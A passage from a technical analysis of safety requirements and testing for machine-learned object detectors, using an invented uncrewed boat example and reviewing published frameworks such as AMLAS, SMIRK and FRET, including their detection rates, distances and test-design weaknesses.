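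Expert knowledge can also reduce the number of combinations to test. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one such method, k-projection coverage. For the boat, an expert might require every combination of colour, sea state and light, which together determine contrast, and only pairs for the other factors. That would take 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 cells or slightly more. This approach assumes that the expert has picked the factors the detector is sensitive to.

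### Situation coverage

Situation coverage measures how many of the possible situations around a vehicle a set of tests includes. The program in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) also uses it to generate tests. It counts how often it has produced each situation, then favours the less frequent ones until all have occurred about equally often.

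This is a good way to find weak cells, but the average of the results is misleading. If a tester gave equal numbers of encounters to the three kinds of conditions in the table above, the system would miss 15% of the boats, compared with 3.7% in the bay. Coverage is also a poor measure of realism. In the simulations in *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), agents that moved at random scored highly because they behaved differently in each run. Little research has checked whether the method finds more faults than random testing, as *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) noted when it set out to compare the two.

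Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply the idea earlier, when developers write the requirements. Their subject is damage and disturbance to car cameras. They propose three stages:

1. Experts select the factors that affect the image, such as a misaligned lens, a scratch or low light. They give each factor a few states, usually "normal" and one or two degrees of damage, and note which factors occur together.
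2. The developer lists all feasible combinations of these states in a grid.
3. Each row of the grid becomes the operating condition for a requirement, so that the system must perform its task under the conditions in that row.

The factors fall into five groups. Manufacturing differences give a grid of 72 situations, ageing 36, use of the vehicle 108, the environment 12 and interactions with other equipment 24. Knowledge of the dependencies between factors reduced only the grid for use of the vehicle, from the full 144 combinations of states to 108.

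The five grids total a manageable 252 rows because each combines factors only within a single group. A scratched lens belongs to "use" and low light to "environment", so no row contains both, although a scratch that is harmless at noon may spread headlight glare at night. Combining all five grids would produce about 80.6 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave methods for selecting the most critical ones to future work.

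Their states also need better definitions. A "low" degree of scratching is one that the AI can tolerate, and a "high" degree is one that impairs object detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians through a "high" scratch would contradict the definition. A measurable state, such as the share of light that the scratched area scatters, would avoid this. The paper's example requirement is that the system must identify pedestrians when the car is 50 m from a crossing, but it gives no detection rate. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show whether the grids would reveal weaknesses that developers would otherwise miss. It still offers a useful way to attach explicit conditions to every requirement.

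### Weighting cells by expected use

Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for the probability of each kind of input in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use such a profile to estimate how often a learned classifier will be wrong:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where λ is the probability of a wrong classification for a random input, λᵢ the probability of one in cell i, and Opᵢ the probability that the next input falls in that cell. This is the same sum as for the bay and the open coast. However, a cell in their method is far smaller than one of the 30,720 test cells. It contains images that differ only by slight changes to their pixels.

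In this method, the assessor first divides the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. She estimates each cell's probability from data collected in use. Then she makes many small random changes to an input within each cell and counts how often the classifier is wrong. Finally, she combines the results into an estimate with an upper confidence bound.

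Dong and colleagues first demonstrated this with a classifier of points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier's error rate was 0.30% when all cells were weighted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by expected use. The second rate was higher because most errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where the points were also most common.

They then tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The vehicle followed a planned route through a simulated wave tank, and YOLOv3, an older object-detection network, had to recognise six objects in its camera images. Each image contained 196,608 numbers, too many to divide into cells directly, so a second network compressed it to eight. The researchers used these eight numbers to estimate how likely the image was to occur in use. They then tested the detector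 on slightly altered versions of a random sample of images and weighted the results.

The researchers trained YOLOv3 once in the normal way and once adversarially, on images altered to provoke mistakes. These are the average precisions on test images:

| Object | Normal training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 97.1 | 91.4 |
| Floating ball | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| Gas canister | 87.4 | 84.3 |
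| Gas tank | 99.3 | 93.8 |
| Oil barrel | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| Docking cage | 91.1 | 71.5 |
| Mean | 91.7 | 85.4 |

The adversarially trained network scored worse on ordinary test images, but its estimated probability of misclassification was lower because it coped better with small changes. Dong and colleagues present these estimates as curves that level off as the sample grows, but give no final figure. The weighting made little difference because the images were about equally likely in use, so the trial shows that the procedure can run on camera images but provides little evidence about the value of the weighting. The table also illustrates the case for floors. Adversarial training lowered the mean score by about 6 points but lowered the score for the docking cage by almost 20, and the vehicle has to find that cage to end its mission.

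The method rests on seven assumptions, and some would be hard to defend for the uncrewed boat. One is that the collected data represent expected use, but developers often deliberately include rare objects more often than they occur. For cells with no labelled images, the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct, on the assumption that the classifier does better than random guessing. If the detector always mistook grey inflatables for water, the majority answer would be "water" and the method would count no error. The researchers concede that detecting regions of very poor performance would need a separate method. They also assess only classification and leave localisation, timing and tracking for later.

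For test cells as large as those in the example, a developer can use the weighted sum without most of these assumptions. She can run extra encounters in rare, difficult cells and weight the results by how often those cells occur. If the boat moves to another coast, she needs new weights but can keep the measured rates. She might estimate the weights from harbour cameras and weather records, but they are least certain for the rarest combinations.

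### Simulation

A simulator can produce any combination of conditions. If each encounter takes 105 images, as it does between 1,000 m and 810 m, then 1.8 million encounters take about 190 million images. The fastest detector in the weather benchmark runs at 153 images per second, so one processor would need about two weeks to run it on all of them, plus the time to generate the images.

Bloomfield and colleagues list the advantages of fully virtual tests, including repeatability and the freedom to stage accidents without danger. They also warn that the images may be unrealistic and that the learned component may behave differently in reality. Real trials can include events that nobody anticipated, but the tester has little control over a trial and can rarely repeat it exactly.

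To replace sea trials with simulated ones, a developer must assume that the detection rate in each simulated cell is close to the rate at sea. As the previous section described, the evidence for this is weak for synthetic weather. A more modest assumption is that the cells with the lowest rates in simulation are also among the hardest at sea. The developer can then use the real encounters to test those cells and some others chosen at random. If the system misses boats in random cells where simulated detection rates were high, the modest assumption fails too.

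### Models that predict across cells

A statistical model can estimate the rate in cells that nobody has tested from the rates in cells that somebody has. A common choice is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_colour + b_length + b_sea + …

where p is the detection rate and each b is a number that the model learns from the trials, one for each value of each factor. For the seven factors in the example it needs only 25 independent numbers, compared with 30,720 separate rates.

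The saving comes from assuming no interactions on this scale. Given the detection rates for the grey boat in both sea conditions and for the white boat in calm water, the model would predict 98% for a white boat among whitecaps, but the true rate is 62%. Adding a term for every pair of values raises the number of terms to 270 and lets the model fit this case, but the model would still miss an interaction among three factors.

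A developer could use a smaller model that predicts the detection rate from only the boat's contrast and the number of pixels it covers, much as the radar equation predicts an echo from cross-section and distance. Colour, light and visibility affect the image largely through contrast, while length, shape and distance affect it largely through pixel count. The model works only if the detector responds to nothing else about the boat, and the braking tests with reflective clothing give reason to doubt this. The developer can check any such model by fitting it without some of the tested cells and comparing its predictions for those cells with the measured rates.

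### Encounters for the uncrewed boat

In the invented example, the developer might allow four misses for each colour, which requires 181 encounters per colour and 1,086 in total. If the true rate is 99% for every colour, the system has about an 80% chance of passing for all six colours. At 96 approaches a day, the trial would take a little over 11 days, but the crew would have to spread those days over several months to get the expected mix of waves, haze and light.

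The number of boats limits the test more than the number of days does. With ten boats of each colour, each boat would make about 18 approaches. Even if the correlation between results for the same boat were only 0.1, the 181 encounters for each colour would provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, barely more than the 59 needed if the system misses none. The developer would gain more from borrowing another fifty boats than from repeating the approaches with the same sixty.

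## Published requirements for learned detectors

The developer in the example might look for an existing, tested detection specification before paying for months of sea trials. Safety standards mostly leave developers to write and test their own. Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, a claim about perception should come with at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate, but Hoss and colleagues report that the standard doesn't prescribe concrete tests. Several research groups have written their own sets of requirements, mostly for cars.

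### AMLAS and the stop sign

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role in the larger system, through requirements, data, training and verification, to deployment. Each stage has a template argument that the developer completes with evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate the method on a self-driving car that must obey traffic signs. Their requirement for stop signs develops as follows:

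1. The car must notice a stop sign early enough to halt without hard braking.
2. Analysts choose an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.
3. The camera takes many images of each sign. From the frame rate and the way the car's software combines detections, the analysts work out how many of those images the detector must get right. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine the distance.
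4. The resulting safety requirement is that the detector finds the sign, in its correct place, in "95% of frames where a stop sign exists within 80 metres".
5. The developer translates this into a measure that suits machine learning. The mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90.
6. A robustness requirement extends the 0.90 to set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.
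7. Data requirements follow, such as images for every viable combination of those levels.

The two safety requirements besides the 95% requirement are that the detector reports a non-existent sign in less than 1% of images and places real signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

The first four steps would suit the uncrewed boat well, because they start from the harm and work towards the detector. But unlike Pai in the runway-sign example, Paterson and colleagues give no speed, braking performance or acceptable number of missed signs, so a reader can't check the 95% or the 80 m. The 95% could also mean two things. If it applies to each sign, the detector in a car at constant speed could miss the sign for only the first 4 m of the 80. If it applies to all images together, the detector could miss one sign in twenty for the whole approach, as with the grey inflatables.

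The translation into mAP is the weakest step. Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes in one number. But a detector that finds nine signs in ten, never reports the tenth and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the machine learning requirement but falls short of the 95% in the safety requirement. The 80 m is also lost, because the mAP requirement, the list of conditions and the example data requirements all omit distance. A developer could therefore meet them all with pictures of signs 30 m away.

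AMLAS has a step that should catch such errors. The developer must validate the machine learning requirements against the original safety requirements, either through expert review or by simulating a system that only just meets the machine learning requirements. For the 1.2 m limit, Paterson and colleagues suggest calculating distances from the images and showing that any box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also breaks the limit. But the assurance case needs the converse, that any box that breaks the limit is too inaccurate for the mAP requirement.

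This holds in only one direction. Take a sign 75 cm wide and a test that accepts boxes with an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. A box of the right size passes if it is up to 25 cm off to one side, which is well within 1.2 m. But a box 41% too large in both dimensions also passes. If the software estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign 80 m away at 57 m.

The robustness requirement mixes measurable conditions with vague ones. It specifies glare as an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees and obscuration as a percentage, but rain and fog only as "low", "med" or "high". The six factors have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Paterson and colleagues don't say whether the 0.90 applies to each combination or to their average.

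The rest of the example is hypothetical. The developer's images come from Germany, so someone has to remove signs that don't exist on British roads, and synthetic images make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain. A graph shows mAP falling below 0.90 as fog thickens, but it is an illustration, not a test result.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from Bosch and the University of York, gives more of the reasoning behind its requirements. In its example, a self-driving car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on it or within a metre of it. The detector may miss each person in no more than "1 in 5 frames" and must place them within 50 cm of their true position.

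Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 m on braking distance. They assume that a car can comfortably slow by about 20 km/h each second on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 m to stop from 60 km/h. At that rate it would need only 25 m, because it would stop in 3 seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h. A car that did not brake would cover 50 m in that time, which may be how the mistake arose. The mistake errs on the safe side, because the extra 25 m gives the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to stop. An assessor can find the mistake only because Gauerhof and colleagues published the speed and the braking rate.

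The requirements allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in one image out of five because the car's limited computing power may prevent it from finding every object in every image, and the next component ignores changes that last for a single image. This justification works only if the limit applies to any five consecutive images. If it applies to all images of a pedestrian together, the detector could miss the pedestrian in six consecutive images out of 30, and the next component would not ignore a gap that long.

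The operating conditions are British roads in daylight and variable weather, and the detector must "perform as required in all situations" the car may meet within them. Gauerhof and colleagues do keep distance in their data requirements, which specify images at a range of distances up to the one the car's decisions depend on. They require a "sufficient range" of weather and pedestrians but don't say what is sufficient. They deliberately don't cover unnecessary stops, so a detector that reported a pedestrian at every crossing would not break any of these requirements.

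### SMIRK, an open pedestrian-braking system

The most complete public set of requirements is for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues developed it in Sweden with industrial partners and published the requirements, data, tests and an assurance case that follows AMLAS (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). SMIRK's radar first picks out any object that the car would hit within 4 seconds. A learned detector then checks the camera image to see whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes.

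Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 new images. The table gives the main requirements as Borg and colleagues wrote them, with the results for the detector alone and with the safety cage:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
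| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four limits. The detector alone produces too many false positives. The safety cage corrects this but rejects so many real pedestrians that too many sequences fail. Borg and colleagues still report that the full system passes, because their test allows 3% of the sequences to fail. The written requirement allows only 1%, and they do not explain the difference.

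The requirement on sequences is the most worth copying, because it makes the limit from the pedestrian crossing precise. Testing against it also reveals misses that come in runs of consecutive images. With the safety cage, SMIRK misses about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 m. If those misses were independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but in the tests 2.3% did. One of the safety cage's rules would produce such runs, because once the cage rejects an object, it rejects that object in every later image.

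The 94.4% understates the detector's performance because its denominator includes 5,880 images that show only a cube or a pyramid. Without them, SMIRK identified 98.0% of the pedestrians. With the safety cage, most of the false positives were boxes around distant children that overlapped too little with the correct box, so a car would still be right to brake for them.

### Where SMIRK's numbers came from

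Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of collisions. They took the 4 seconds from an earlier pedestrian detection system and confirmed that this leaves enough room to brake at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 m in 4 seconds, which is within the 80 m limit. But the operating conditions include pedestrians moving at up to 15 km/h. If one runs towards the car at that speed, the two are 94 m apart 4 seconds before they would collide, and none of the numerical requirements applies at that distance.

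The developers set the confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on the development data. At the same threshold, the rate in the independent test was 0.21%. This shows why a rate measured on the data used to choose the threshold can't support a claim about new data.

### Results by group

SMIRK must recognise upright pedestrians "irrespective of" their pose, size and appearance, which resembles the example's "any colour". Borg and colleagues set no separate limit for each group, but they report results that allow a comparison. These are the shares of images in which SMIRK missed the person, at all distances:

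| Group | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Man | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Person touching the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

The safety cage hardly changed the number of misses for the woman but increased the misses for the man almost fiftyfold. The man in these images was a construction worker, while the training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The safety cage probably rejected him as a non-pedestrian because of his work clothes. Reflective clothing also made a large difference in the braking tests.

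Most of the missed children were beyond 80 m, where children cover few pixels. The system missed 24% of children at that range and 0.6% of those within 80 m. Missing people at the edge of the image is a more serious problem, because someone who has just stepped into view from the roadside may be about to cross. Detection of these people alone would not meet the 93% requirement, but they appear in so few images that they barely affect the overall result.

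Each of the first three groups also has only one simulated figure, so the 202,712 test images with pedestrians show just three people, each following the same 616 paths. For a claim about appearance, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 200,000.

### What the simulator leaves out

Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operating conditions narrow so that they could complete the whole assurance case. The conditions are a rural single-lane road with no other traffic, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, clean sensors, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. They are stated explicitly, but "clear" is not defined by a visibility in kilometres.

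In system tests with 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK detected the person and braked every time, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. The detector met its requirements, but the car had too little room to stop. The uncrewed boat would have the same problem if another boat came out from behind a headland.

The simulator also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be on a road. Nothing appears in an image unless a developer has put it there, so the images contain no dogs, signposts or shadows that resemble a person. The tests for false braking used only spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, which all had the same simple radar echo. Borg and colleagues found that the detector could not tell pedestrians from such shapes until its training images included cylinders. They regard the choice of negative examples for simulated data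 as an open question. For the uncrewed boat, where whitecaps and sun glitter cause many of the false alarms, results from such a simulator would be weak evidence that the detector meets the limit of one false alarm per hour.

### Requirements in formal logic

Some of the ambiguity in these requirements comes from ordinary English. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements. An engineer writes the requirement in restricted English, with fixed fields for when it applies, which component it concerns, the probability, the deadline and what must be true. The tool translates the sentence into a formula, which other software can check against a model of the system.

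The aerospace company RTX supplied 21 requirements for a system that perceives an aircraft's surroundings during taxiing, take-off and landing. Several concern incursions, when something enters the runway that should not be there. In one of these, whenever an incursion occurs, the detector must report it within 10 ticks (steps of time) with a probability above 0.9999. With shortened names, the formula is

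P≥1 [ G ( incursion ⇒ P>0.9999 [ F≤10 detected ] ) ]

G means "at every step", and F≤10 means "at some point from now until ten steps later". The inner P is the probability of detection within that time, starting from a step with an incursion. The outer P≥1 requires the whole statement to hold with probability 1.

The formula specifies what the 0.9999 applies to. Mavridou and colleagues considered placing the probability at the start of the sentence but found that a system could then pass merely because the condition was rare. For example, if boats approached on only 3% of voyages, a system that never detected anything would meet the requirement "with a probability of 95%, if a boat approaches, the system confirms it", because no boat approaches on the other 97%.

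FRET also makes the engineer decide when the clock starts. "Upon" applies a requirement once, at the moment when a condition becomes true, and "whenever" applies it at every step while the condition stays true. For the uncrewed boat, a suitable sentence would be:

*Upon boat_in_view the detection_system shall with probability >= 0.95 before within_810m satisfy boat_confirmed.*

This gives the system one chance per encounter. With "whenever", the requirement would apply again at every step, and no detector could meet it for a boat that kept approaching, because it would be too late once the boat had come within 810 m.

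The logic can express either a minimum or an average detection rate across conditions. In RTX's formula, the 99.99% must hold from every step at which the model has an incursion. The detector must therefore reach 99.99% in both fog and clear air if the model has a separate state for each, but only on average if one state covers both.

However, writing a requirement formally doesn't show that its number is right. The plain-English version of another RTX requirement specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", but its formula has 0.9999. Taken literally, the English would let the detector miss 99 incursions out of 100. The formula makes clear which number the software will check, but someone still has to justify that number. The engineers must also decide how long a tick lasts and what counts as "detected", which raises the same questions about boxes and thresholds.

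The model also needs numerical values. Suppose it treats each step as an independent chance to detect the incursion. Over eleven steps, counting the first, a detection probability of only 57% per step gives an overall probability above 99.99%. Like Pai's assumption of independent images, this assumption could allow a detector to pass even if it never recognises a certain kind of vehicle.

FRET could express all 21 of RTX's requirements and 334 of the 391 in the evaluation. Many of the rest involved time limits that FRET doesn't support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". Checking that the RTX formulas matched what the engineers intended took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. A boat developer with four clauses might need only an afternoon, and would probably discover some disagreements about what the clauses mean.

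### Naval cameras and ship classification

Thales UK presented an assurance framework for machine learning with naval cameras at a conference in April 2026 (Murali, 2026, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*). The framework is aligned with AMLAS and sets stricter demands as the crew's role shrinks from taking part in each decision to only supervising. It includes health monitoring and watchdogs, which are devices that detect when a program has stopped responding. It uses one hazard analysis method for malfunctions and another for use in unsuitable surroundings. Setting stricter demands for greater autonomy applies directly to a boat with nobody aboard, but the published outline gives no detection distance, detection rate or object size.

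Developers should also check the rules of the boat's classification society, if it has one. These organisations inspect ships and set technical rules for them, which may include detection requirements.

No set of requirements in the table specifies distance, detection rate, objects and operating conditions, all with values measurable at sea. SMIRK comes closest, but its objects are figures from a simulator's catalogue.

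| Requirement set | Distance | Rate | Objects | Conditions | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs (Paterson and colleagues) | Within 80 m | 95% of images; false signs in under 1% | Stop signs on the car's planned path | Levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage, some without units | Speed, braking and acceptable misses, with no values given |
| Pedestrian crossing (Gauerhof and colleagues) | 50 m from the crossing | At most 1 miss in 5 images; no limit on false alarms | People on the crossing or within 1 m of it | British roads, daylight, variable weather | Braking from 60 km/h; ability of the next component to ignore single misses |
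| SMIRK (Borg and colleagues) | Within 80 m, and within 50 m for misses | 93% of images; 99% of five-image sequences with at most one miss; 0.1% false positives per image | One upright pedestrian of any size or appearance | Rural road, clear day, sun overhead, up to 70 km/h | AMLAS guidance, the crossing example, earlier research and feasibility tests |
| Runway incursions (Mavridou and colleagues) | In one requirement, before an unsafe distance, with no value in the formula | Over 99% at the next step in automatic take-off mode; over 99.99% in two others, one of them within 10 ticks | Runway incursions | Automatic take-off mode in one requirement; no weather or light in the incursion formulas | RTX's requirements |
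| Naval cameras (Murali) | None in the outline | None in the outline | None in the outline | Hazard analysis of unsuitable surroundings | None in the outline |

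## Whether meeting the specification establishes the claim

Put together, the four clauses of the example's specification replace "the system detects small vessels" with this claim:

*While the uncrewed boat travels at up to 20 knots, in visibility of at least 2 km (by the 2% definition), in sea state 3 or below and with the sun above the horizon, the system confirms an approaching boat by the time it is 810 m away in at least 95% of encounters with boats of each colour, and raises at most one false alarm per hour under way. The claim covers boats with a hull 3 to 10 m long that shows at least 0.5 m above the water, if they approach head-on at up to 15 knots and are in plain view from at least 1,000 m. Only land, structures and other vessels can take a boat out of plain view.*

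An annex would define a hit and fix the confidence threshold and the rule of 15 hits in 30 images.

An assessor can test this claim, but passing the trial doesn't by itself show what the owner wants to know, which is whether the system detects small vessels well enough for the boat to go to sea with nobody aboard. Bloomfield and colleagues require a side claim here. A developer who replaces "the system has this property" with "the system meets these requirements" must show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are clear, testable and feasible. Complete requirements cover every applicable safety issue, and valid ones reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Requirements can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a speed limit of 20 knots is well-defined but may be too high to be safe.

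The side claim connects the specification to safety. The developer also has to connect the trial to the specification, because no trial can include every encounter. The whole argument therefore has five premises:

1. The requirements are well-defined.
2. They omit no factor that matters.
3. Their numbers suffice for safety.
4. The tests represent use.
5. Between the tested points, the system behaves much as it does at them.

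### Loose terms and impossible cases

"Head-on" is the loosest term left in the claim. No crew steers exactly at another boat for a kilometre, and a developer who has seen a miss could argue that it shouldn't count because the other boat was 8 degrees off the bow. The assessor can prevent this by setting a rule before the trial, for example that each boat must stay within 5 degrees of the other's bow from 1,000 m to 810 m. Someone who hasn't seen the detection results can then apply the rule to the satellite logs.

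Feasibility is a harder problem. As the section on weather showed, the camera effectively can't record a grey hull against a dark sea in 2 km visibility. On the same assumptions, the hull still differs from the sea by less than one of the camera's 256 brightness steps in 5 km visibility and by about two steps in 10 km visibility. Training can't help much when the camera hardly records the difference. The 95% is an average over the weather for each colour, so a system with one camera can meet it only if less than 5% of encounters with grey boats happen in such conditions. Otherwise the developer needs a much higher minimum visibility or a second sensor.

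### A dirty lens

The specification sets no condition for the lens. Suppose the trial crew wiped it every morning, but in service the boat stays out for five days. Spray dries on the glass and leaves a film of salt, which spreads light across the image. The visibility is 10 km, the sea is calm and the sun is up, so every stated condition holds, yet the system misses half the boats.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express the problem with a formula from earlier work by Zave and Jackson:

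D, S ⊨ R

A system that follows the specification S satisfies the requirement R, meaning what people want from it, if the assumptions D about its surroundings hold. Nobody had written down the assumption in D that the lens was clean. Bennaceur and colleagues search for such failures in simulation and then change S, R or D. For the boat, adding a washer and wiper changes S. Requiring full performance only at low speed while the view is impaired changes R, and adding "someone has cleaned the lens in the last 24 hours" to the operating conditions changes D.

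They demonstrate the method on a simulated car that must brake for pedestrians. The car failed for small children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Few developers would have thought to list the direction of crossing as a factor.

Bennaceur and colleagues set aside failures that occur outside the intended operating conditions. They take a failure in extreme fog, for example, as a sign that those conditions need clearer limits. This is reasonable for fog, but a developer could dismiss almost any failure by narrowing D afterwards. An assessor should ask how the boat will detect that it has left the narrower limits, and how often that will happen. The search also varies only the factors built into the simulator, so it can't find failures caused by salt on the lens if the simulator doesn't model salt. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that it finds every failure.

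The best reply to this defeater combines hazard analysis, records of past accidents and limited initial deployment. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can be absolutely sure of completeness except in trivial cases, and they suggest limited deployment as one way to gain confidence. A few five-day voyages with an escort boat would probably reveal the salt, but would be less likely to reveal a factor that appears once a year.

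### Whether 95% and 810 m are enough

A claim can be clear and well supported but still much too weak. Bloomfield and colleagues give several examples of claims that public data might support, including that a self-driving car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. They put the equivalent figure for conventional vehicles in the United States at about 2.

The choice of 95% as the boat's detection rate depends partly on an invented figure for how other crews behave, which is that 99 of 100 turn away in time. At those rates, there is one collision every ten years. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people may behave differently around an autonomous system. If local boaters noticed that the uncrewed boat usually turns early and began to rely on it, so that only 95 of 100 turned away themselves, there would be a collision every two years. Returning to one every ten years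 would take a detection rate of 99%, which needs about five times as many encounters to demonstrate as 95% does.

No analysis before launch can establish how people will react. The developer can set a stricter requirement to allow for this uncertainty, then record how often other boats give way and use those records to recalculate the required rate. This approach is sound if the assurance case includes, in advance, the result that would make the owner stop using the boat.

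### Perception assumptions left unstated

Other parts of the assurance case rely on the detection claim. Suppose the control engineers prove mathematically that the boat always passes at least 50 m from another vessel. Their calculation starts from that vessel's position, so the proof covers only vessels the system has detected. Unless someone writes down this limitation, a reader may take the proof as a guarantee about all vessels.

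A survey of research papers suggests that such omissions are common. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance for physical systems run by software. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and gave each one or more labels. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for models. Perception assumptions had a smaller share among safety guarantees, the most common kind, than among guarantees of feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

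The percentages alone don't prove this, because some of the guarantees may not depend on perception. The survey's selection of papers probably under-represents perception research, and its broad label for abstract models may include some perception assumptions. Li and colleagues also note that authors may omit assumptions for lack of space, and that deployed systems may not have the gaps found in papers.

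One paper in the survey states such an assumption. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The boat's confirmation rule has a similar form, with m = 30 and k = 15. The control engineers could therefore state that their proof holds as long as the detector misses the other boat in at most 15 of any 30 consecutive images after confirmation. The testers could check this on the recordings they already have. Li and colleagues also recommend showing how a guarantee changes as perception gets worse. The owner could then see whether a system that slightly exceeds the 15-image limit would pass the other boat at 45 m or hit it.

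### Training towards the test, and software updates

If the developer knows which sixty boats the assessor will use, the quickest way to pass is to train the system on photographs of those boats. The system might then confirm them in 99% of encounters but other boats in only 88%. More approaches by the same boats would never reveal the difference. A trial with 59 boats that the developer had never seen would almost certainly reveal it, because a system with an 88% rate has a 0.05% chance of confirming all of them.

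Keeping the test boats secret solves most of the problem, but a developer who fails learns something about the test and can try again. Even if the developer learns nothing, a system whose true detection rate is exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing each trial of 59 encounters, and about a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten trials. The assessor should therefore limit the number of attempts, use new boats each time and report the failures along with the pass.

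After a software update, the system in service is no longer the one that passed the tests. If black boats make up a tenth of encounters, retraining might raise the overall detection rate from 97% to 98% even though the rate for black boats falls from 97% to 90%. Repeating the full sea trial after every update would take months, but leaving the old software in place may also be dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to weigh both risks.

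Testing on recorded encounters is cheaper. Until the uncrewed boat starts to turn, its camera images don't depend on what the detector reports, so the developer can run the old and new software on the same recordings and examine every encounter where their results differ. With 181 recordings for each colour, a fall in the detection rate to 90% for black boats would be obvious. The developer should keep these recordings out of training and add new ones regularly, or they will become another familiar test. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest releasing changes to a few vehicles first, which would limit the harm from a fault that the recordings don't reveal.

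### A new kind of craft

Suppose a hire company brings hydrofoil boats to the bay. They are 6 m long and travel at 15 knots on thin struts that hold the underside of the hull 0.8 m above the water. They meet every condition in the object clause, but the developer tested only boats whose hulls sit in the water.

At 810 m the struts are less than half a pixel wide, so even a good detector will probably draw its box around the hull alone. Software that takes the bottom of the box as the waterline will then place the boat at about 1,100 m. By the time its estimate falls to 810 m, the true distance is 594 m and the collision is 33 seconds away, but the planned response takes 45 seconds. The specification's rule for a hit also fails here, because it requires the box to end near the waterline. A labeller who follows the rule strictly will count a correctly outlined hull as a miss. If the labeller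 instead draws the reference box around the hull, the detection will count as a hit and the error in distance will be overlooked.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains how a system can be within its operating conditions but outside what its model has learned. Some gaps in what the model has learned come from missing or faulty data, as when a traffic sign appears in only a few training images. Others come from training, since a developer can choose the settings that give the highest overall score and still get a model that hasn't learned a particular sign. The stated limits on weather and hull length don't show where either kind of gap lies.

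For existing craft, the best reply is to sample encounters at random from actual use, rather than test fixed points and assume similar behavior between them. The measured rate then reflects the boats and conditions that occur, whether or not anyone has listed them. But the rate is an average, and a trial of affordable size can easily miss rare cases in which the system fails. The trial also can't include boats that first appear after it ends.

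Mathematical proofs of stability don't establish the claim either. For some networks, software can prove that tiny changes to a particular image, such as slightly brightening a few pixels, won't alter the answer. A hydrofoil is a much larger change than that. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that such proofs add only limited confidence for uses like autonomous vehicles.

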